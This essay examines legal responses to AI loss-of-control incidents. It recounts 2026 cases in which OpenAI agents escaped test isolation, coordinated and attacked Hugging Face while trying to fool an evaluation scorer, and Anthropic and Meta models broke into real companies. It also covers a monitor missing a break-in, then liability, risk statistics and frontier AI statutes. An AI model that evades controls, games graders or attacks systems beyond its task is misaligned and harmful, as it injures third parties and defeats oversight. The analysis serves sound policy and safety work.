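# Legal responses to loss of control over autonomous AI systems, and the problem of sudden harms

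## What loss of control means, and what happened in 2026

Loss of control means that an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. Researchers and policymakers treated it mainly as a future danger until the summer of 2026, when three American AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In the largest case, in July, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

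Before such an event, the law places duties on the companies that build and test these systems. Once the event begins, the law covers reporting the incident, stopping the system, containing the damage, and deciding who is responsible and who pays the victims.

### The basic vocabulary

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. A model acts as an agent when it is given a command line and the task of getting into a test server, but not when it only answers a question about network security. A company can run one model as thousands of agents at once, each a separate copy with its own task, which is how one test at one company could produce many attackers. Much of the new legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power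 or money spent on training them, or by the developer's revenue.

A model's developer is the company that builds it, and its deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. If a hospital runs a scheduling agent on a model bought from OpenAI, the hospital is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. In the July attack OpenAI was both, because it was testing its own models. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also involved an outside contractor, Irregular, which had built the test environments, so fault might lie with the AI company, with Irregular, or with both.

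Lawmakers can impose duties on these companies before any harm happens, or make them pay for harm afterward. A company can breach a duty of the first kind, such as an obligation to test a model or submit to an audit, without hurting anybody. Liability after the event takes two main forms. Negligence makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a victim of the July attack who relied on it would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Strict liability makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, so the dispute in court is about whether the company's system caused the harm and whether the rule covers that kind of activity. Both forms are less effective against a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might award, because it has little financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that exceeds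 its assets.

A reportable incident is an event that the law requires a developer to report to an authority, though statutes name and define these events differently. A stop order is a binding order from a government or court to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. In the United States, federal law can displace a state's rules, which is called preemption. A sudden harm is serious damage from a single event that unfolds faster than a regulator or court can act, as opposed to damage that builds up over months or years.

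### Strict and loose definitions of loss of control

"Outside anyone's control" doesn't specify how long the condition must last or how bad it must be. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, limits "loss of control" to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under that definition, if an agent does serious damage overnight and an engineer switches it off the next morning, the agent has malfunctioned badly, but nobody has lost control of it.

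*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected a range of definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, is close to the Report's because it requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A 2025 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, has no such condition but refers to systems that pose catastrophic and existential risks. As Stix and colleagues read it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

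The loosest wording they quote is in a bill that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in 2025. It lists several kinds of behaviour by an AI system, any one of which appears to be enough. These include acting contrary to its instructions, breaking rules that its operators set, operating beyond the scope they intended, and subverting a shutdown mechanism. The list ends with a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A developer's lawyer could argue that "otherwise" applies the requirement of harm to humanity to the whole list, which would narrow it a great deal. The more natural reading is that an agent qualifies just by going outside its assignment.

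The choice of definition matters because legislators have begun to use the term. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report. A narrow definition could exclude early warnings. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", where officials stop taking the term seriously because it covers every misbehaving program.

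They propose distinguishing degrees of loss of control. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and rated each on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then derived three categories. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is relatively easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and may require great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The boundaries are deliberately inexact, so a statute could not simply copy them, but the categories distinguish how much damage an AI system did from whether anyone could stop it, while the phrase "loss of control" covers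 both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of a model's ability to attack software. Each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Two models took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

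OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its technical report, agents in a training run had gained internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed instances of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were messaging one another. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The people leading that response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

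On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board for themselves. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single Hugging Face machine.

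According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets for its users), took full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached any software that Hugging Face released.

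Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company said it had closed the way in, informed law enforcement, and found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It did not know whose model was behind the attack.

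At first, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Its agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert about unusual activity that day led OpenAI's security team to investigate. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its clean-up, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. A week later it added that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and into a few more during other evaluations.

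The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its technical report with a summary, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published the findings of a short investigation they had carried out on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found the message board. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

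METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the agents' wish to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July statement had described an attempt to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's database, but METR found that the agents had little need of stolen answers, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They had also read the research paper behind ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, as well as the flag itself. METR drew on the message board and some 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it called often unreliable.

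OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but it supports METR's main point that most of the agents already had the correct flag. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their results. Most of the pressure came from tasks that the agents could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that some were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test.

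No human directed any of this. The agents' written reasoning, which is the text a model produces before it acts, shows that some of them noticed the problem. One wrote that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to pursuing its goal.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. On 27 July Anthropic told the two affected organisations it could reach by then, neither of which had noticed anything, and it told the public on 30 July.

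In every case the model was looking for a flag in a fictional setting. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake that two companies had failed to notice had left the connection open. Unlike the OpenAI agents, these models reached the internet without having to defeat a barrier.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 potential targets and broke into one company's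 application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a fourth incident that the earlier search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic published the incident in a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

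Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude believed it was in a simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about themselves. It had re-run the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with the evidence altered, and found that clearer signs of a real target did little to change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and a habit of reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The research model that had stopped on its own also looked less reassuring, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. The later account deserves more weight because it rests on experiments rather than on the models' own words. It also matters for deciding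 who is at fault, because a contractor can fix an open connection, but a model that ignores signs of a real victim is a hazard wherever its developer runs it.

Meta has published far less. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in a third party's service. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dated the disclosure to 5 August and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular told NPR (2026) that this was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's, but Meta has not named the victim and would not give more detail about what its model did. The only account of damage is in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cites an unnamed person who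 said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

### Whether anyone lost control

By the Report's definition, the companies did not lose control in any of the incidents they documented. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted the model's training and use. It had missed one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. The clean-up involved rebuilding clusters and replacing credentials at both companies, but OpenAI could turn the models off because they were running on its infrastructure. At Anthropic, each run ended after roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, long before anybody knew it needed to be stopped.

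OpenAI could have regained control at any moment but did not know that it needed to, because no one there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. That may not fully explain why it ended, since METR found that a large share of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July and could not establish why.

The looser definitions fit much better. OpenAI's agents went beyond the scope their operators intended and got around the controls on them, which is enough to meet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition on its natural reading. Anthropic's models are a closer call because they were told to attack something and were never told which systems were off limits, but Anthropic had meant them to stay inside a simulation, and they did not. The little that Meta has disclosed suggests that its case also fits the looser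 definitions.

All of these events look like Deviations on Apollo Research's scales. There are no known deaths or losses close to a billion dollars. The documented damage is stolen credentials, copied and deleted data, altered systems and repair work. The companies' reports don't include the cost of this damage, so its place on the severity scale is a judgement based on the facts they describe.

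## Why sudden harms are hard for the law

Most safety regulation relies on harm that repeats. To set a speed limit, a road authority counts the crashes on a stretch of road, divides by the traffic to get a rate, and picks a limit. The police enforce it, and a year later the authority counts again and adjusts the limit if crashes are still too frequent. Environmental agencies control air pollution in much the same way. People get hurt while the authority is learning, but the early injuries are few compared with those a better rule will prevent.

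This sequence fails when the first serious event may also be the worst one. The authority starts with no record of losses from which to calculate a rate, so any limit it sets is partly a guess. Enforcement is also too slow. Inspections and court orders take days at best, while OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. Even an authority that could act within hours might not know when to do so. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

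Sudden harms can also hit many victims at once. Car crashes mostly injure a few people at a time, so an insurer can pay this year's victims out of everyone else's premiums. That doesn't work if most of the people paying premiums suffer the loss on the same day. A single malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, none of which the model had specifically targeted. Insurers also need to estimate how likely a loss is before they can spread it, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that for AI both the probability and the severity are still indeterminate.

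The last step, adjustment, depends on having time to correct a mistake. A road authority can lower a speed limit that it set too high, but no later rule can undo deaths or the theft of data.

The difficulty depends on a harm's complexity as well as its speed. Tran borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis W. Pauly that sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly someone has to respond. The scheme places reactor accidents among the simpler risks with long time horizons, because the victims and the location are identifiable and the effects last for years. Private insurers can cover part of that risk with state backing. Financial crises and attacks on critical infrastructure are complex and fast. Tran expects governments to improvise and act alone in response to them, although the danger also gives governments a strong reason to cooperate. An AI agent that breaks into one company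 belongs with the simpler risks, but one that spreads through the systems of many companies in several countries would be closer to a financial crisis.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading software has already caused a loss too fast for any regulator to interrupt. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found that Knight had left a disused function in the program that routed its customers' orders. In late July, Knight installed new code incorrectly. Some orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more.

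While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders into the market. According to the SEC, by the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already covered this danger. It requires brokers that provide access to the market to have risk controls for mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC charged Knight with breaching the rule, in its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. In October 2013, more than 14 months after the loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting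 or denying the findings, as the financial trade publication Investment Executive reported. The settlement also included a censure, a cease-and-desist order and a review by an independent consultant, according to NYU Law's database of enforcement cases.

The penalty was about 2.6% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. The trading losses fell on Knight itself and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Few companies will have a stronger financial motive to prevent an accident, yet Knight failed to act on automated emails that the faulty code had generated before the market opened. A cap that automatically blocked orders once they passed a set total could have limited the damage within the 45 minutes, even if nobody read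 the emails.

Knight's router was a simpler hazard than an AI agent because it only repeated one mistake until Knight stopped it. OpenAI's agents searched for ways around a control, so a fixed cap on an agent's actions would need to withstand attempts to get past it.

### Liability or safety regulation

Knight paid for its own mistake, but a developer whose agents attack other companies pays for the damage only if the law requires it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four things that determine whether liability after the event works better than safety regulation before it: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the law already broadly follows this logic, leaving most ordinary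 accidents to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the problem mathematically. In the model, a company spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident would cause harm h. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the probability that somebody sues, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a lawsuit is less than certain, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on care.

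Regulation avoids this problem because the company has to meet the standard whatever its assets. But in the model the regulator can't observe how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability alone is best when lawsuits are certain and companies can pay in full. If either condition fails badly enough, regulation alone does as well as any combination. Between these extremes, the best policy uses both, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

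Companies tend to understand their own activities better than officials do, which is usually a reason to favour liability. An AI developer has the model, the logs and the test results, while a regulator mostly sees what the developer sends. But developers understood the harms of 2026 poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of behaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its boundaries.

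Shavell extended his model to companies that underestimate a risk. These companies take even less care, and regulation can correct this if the regulator knows the true risk, but it is doubtful that any AI regulator does. A regulator could compare reports from several developers better than one developer could, and so notice that the same contractor had built the test environments at both Anthropic and Meta. These are stronger reasons for duties to test and report than for a precise numerical limit on risk.

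Suddenness worsens the problem that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A company whose product causes gradual harm loses its first lawsuits while it is still solvent, and can then fix or withdraw the product. In a sudden disaster, the company becomes liable for all the damage at once, too late for the threat of liability to influence its decisions. This may not matter for the cases documented in 2026, because the damage was small, but it would matter for a harm larger than the developer's assets.

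The chance of a lawsuit is harder to judge. Shavell had in mind harm that victims can't trace to its source or that is spread thinly over many people. A sudden disaster is at least easy to notice, but smaller break-ins are not. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked learned who was responsible only because the developers searched their own records. A developer that searched less carefully would have faced a smaller risk of being sued.

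The main argument for relying on liability is administrative cost. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a liability system costs money only when harm occurs, whereas regulators spend money all the time. Lawsuits are expensive, though, with a dollar or more in costs for each dollar that reaches a victim, by the estimates he cites. Monitoring AI systems is also expensive. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. But a regulator would only have to supervise the few companies that build frontier models, and the expense would be small compared with a catastrophic loss.

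For a harm that no developer could pay for, Shavell's framework favours regulation in advance, with liability as a supplement for smaller incidents. The formula may understate the case for regulation because it adds up expected costs, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars counts the same as the certain loss of a million dollars. Anyone who gives extra weight to irreversible losses would want stricter rules than the formula implies.

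### What 141,006 test runs can show

Both systems need an estimate of p(x), the probability of an accident. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Anthropic's July review, which found three break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 2 per 100,000. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three events. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

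The rate also depends on what one counts. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 4 per 100,000. Anthropic's wider search, with the fourth incident included, gives four in 481 million transcripts, or about 8 per billion, more than 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The wider set included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, in which a break-in was probably much less likely. The models hadn't become safer between the two searches. A developer that wanted to look safe could truthfully report the lower rate.

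None of these runs caused a catastrophe, but that record only puts an upper bound on the risk. Let r be the chance of catastrophe in a single run. The chance of no catastrophe in N independent runs is (1 − r)^N, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So after N runs without a catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence only that r is below about 3/N.

For 141,006 runs that ceiling is 21 per million, which matches the break-in rate only because there happened to be three break-ins. The true rate of catastrophe could be zero, but a developer that launched a million similar runs a year could also average as many as 21 catastrophes a year and still have a reasonable chance of producing this record. To show that the rate was below one in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean runs, all under conditions in which a catastrophe was possible.

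The number of runs also matters because courts in negligence cases judge how carefully a company acted and mostly ignore how often. Shavell showed that a company under this rule takes proper care each time but engages in the activity too much, because it doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite that care. A developer that tests carefully could double its runs, and roughly double the expected harm, without becoming any more negligent.

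These calculations all assume that runs are independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face amounts to about 700 failures if each run is counted separately, but the agents were sharing information, and it was one event with one set of causes. Anthropic's agents worked alone, but their failures also had a common source, the contractor's misconfigured test environments.

Shared causes make a clean record much less informative. Suppose runs come in batches of 1,000 that share a network, so a failure in one is a failure in all. Then 141,006 runs amount to about 141 independent trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 21 in a million per run to about 2% per batch. A regulator who only counted runs would badly overestimate how safe the developer had shown the system to be.

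### Industries that already regulate sudden accidents

The law already addresses the risk of sudden harm in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate for a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it can run a reactor. In the European Union, chemical sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances have to prepare safety reports and emergency plans. These duties apply even if the plant or aircraft concerned has never had an accident.

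These industries also have ways to estimate the chance of a disaster without waiting for one. Nuclear engineers divide a possible accident into steps, such as the failure of a pump followed by the failure of its backup. They estimate the probability of each step from tests and operating records, then combine the results. The method is weakest when a single cause defeats several protections together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled the emergency generators of several reactors.

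Something similar is possible for AI agents. A break-in of the kind Anthropic had can happen only if a test environment is open to the internet, the model attacks a real target, and the monitoring fails to stop it. A developer can measure how often the second occurs by recreating the situation in a simulation. When Anthropic did so, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to the real world, but they suggest that break-ins were rare more because few test environments were open to the internet than because the models showed restraint. The difference between the models also shows how quickly a measured rate can go out of date when a developer releases a new model.

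The third step has the same weakness as the generators at Fukushima. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents and found that the ones designed to block actions as they happened were reliable. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The same error would have defeated both the model's own caution and the monitor, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that both fail.

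Near misses are the other source of warning. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to a system run by NASA, and investigators can look for patterns before anyone dies. The 2026 break-ins were near misses in this sense, so the law has some evidence to work with. But a near miss helps only if somebody recognises it. OpenAI let its test run continue after the alert in June, and Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A pilot usually knows about a near collision, but a developer may have to search millions of transcripts to learn that one of its agents broke into a company.

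### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether an AI catastrophe would have to be sudden. In what she calls a decisive risk, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

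If she is right, regulators have more to work with than the problem of the first event suggests, because smaller harms leave a record, and an authority can measure them and tighten its rules. But each harm may look tolerable to the agency responsible for it, with no agency responsible for the total. The final shock could also be sudden, so even an accumulative risk would still require emergency powers.

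Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers both gradual dependence, in which people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them or can no longer agree to switch them off, and groups of agents that interact too fast for human oversight. For both he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. These suit fast failures well, and one could have helped Knight Capital. They seem poorly suited to dependence, because they work only if people can do without the system for a while. If the staff of a power grid can no longer run it by hand, switching off the AI could itself cause sudden harm.

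## Duties on developers before an incident

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to switch off its models' safeguards and have the models attack software in July 2026. It still would not need permission under the AI safety laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028. Most of these laws require a developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing extreme risks. They differ in whom they cover, who checks the developer's work, and when the duties begin.

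| | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties need revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan | State officials, with no required audit | January 2026 |
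| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a yearly audit | Independent auditors and state officials | January 2027, with plans and audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The companies and their auditors | September 2026, with no legal force |

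The operations in the second column are the individual arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to more models than the American laws because its computing threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

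The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories have to assess four risks for every covered model: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes. The attack on Hugging Face arguably fits this definition, because OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents at the time.

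A signatory decides for itself how much of each risk is acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and commits to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk stays within that limit. It sends a report to the AI Office before release but doesn't have to wait for approval.

### California's SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Nearly all of it depends on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.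 The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm must also arise "from a single incident", which makes SB 53 a law about sudden harms. A version from July 2025 also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", although it set a higher threshold for deaths and serious injuries, at more than 100 people. Without the words about a course of conduct, if one developer's AI agents stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over several months, the developer could argue that the $2 billion loss came from 200 incidents, each far below the damage threshold.

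A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and comply with a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and secures unreleased models, but the company decides the content. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments.

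Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their recommendations.

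The legislature then removed more of SB 1047's approach while drafting SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators struck out that requirement, according to the amendment history in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 53* (2025).

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's original RAISE Act also banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed with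 the legislature on changes that brought the law into line with SB 53.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and drops the ban. But it gives officials more power over the details than California's law does, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule on their own in California but need the office's agreement in New York.

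New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the Act provides no procedure for rejecting a model as unsafe, so the requirement works as a register of companies rather than a licence.

Illinois copied both the California framework and the New York register in SB 315. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever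 is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which SB 315 created, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, including the trade secrets and security details that developers may remove from what they publish. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

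The auditor does not have to test any models or decide whether the company's framework is good enough, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. The framework and audit requirements begin in 2028, but the text sets no such delay for the summaries of internal-use assessments. Companies may therefore have to submit those summaries in 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework that governs them.

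### Finding someone to check

The value of an audit requirement depends on the auditors, and California passed two laws in 2026 to create a supply of them. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency certify "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems. Governor Newsom approved it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

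These laws regulate those who check AI developers, but neither appears to require developers to undergo checks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until the start of 2028 to certify the first verifiers. The clearest sign that the laws leave a gap came on 18 September, nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require independent verification of the frameworks and outside evaluators at AI companies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*).

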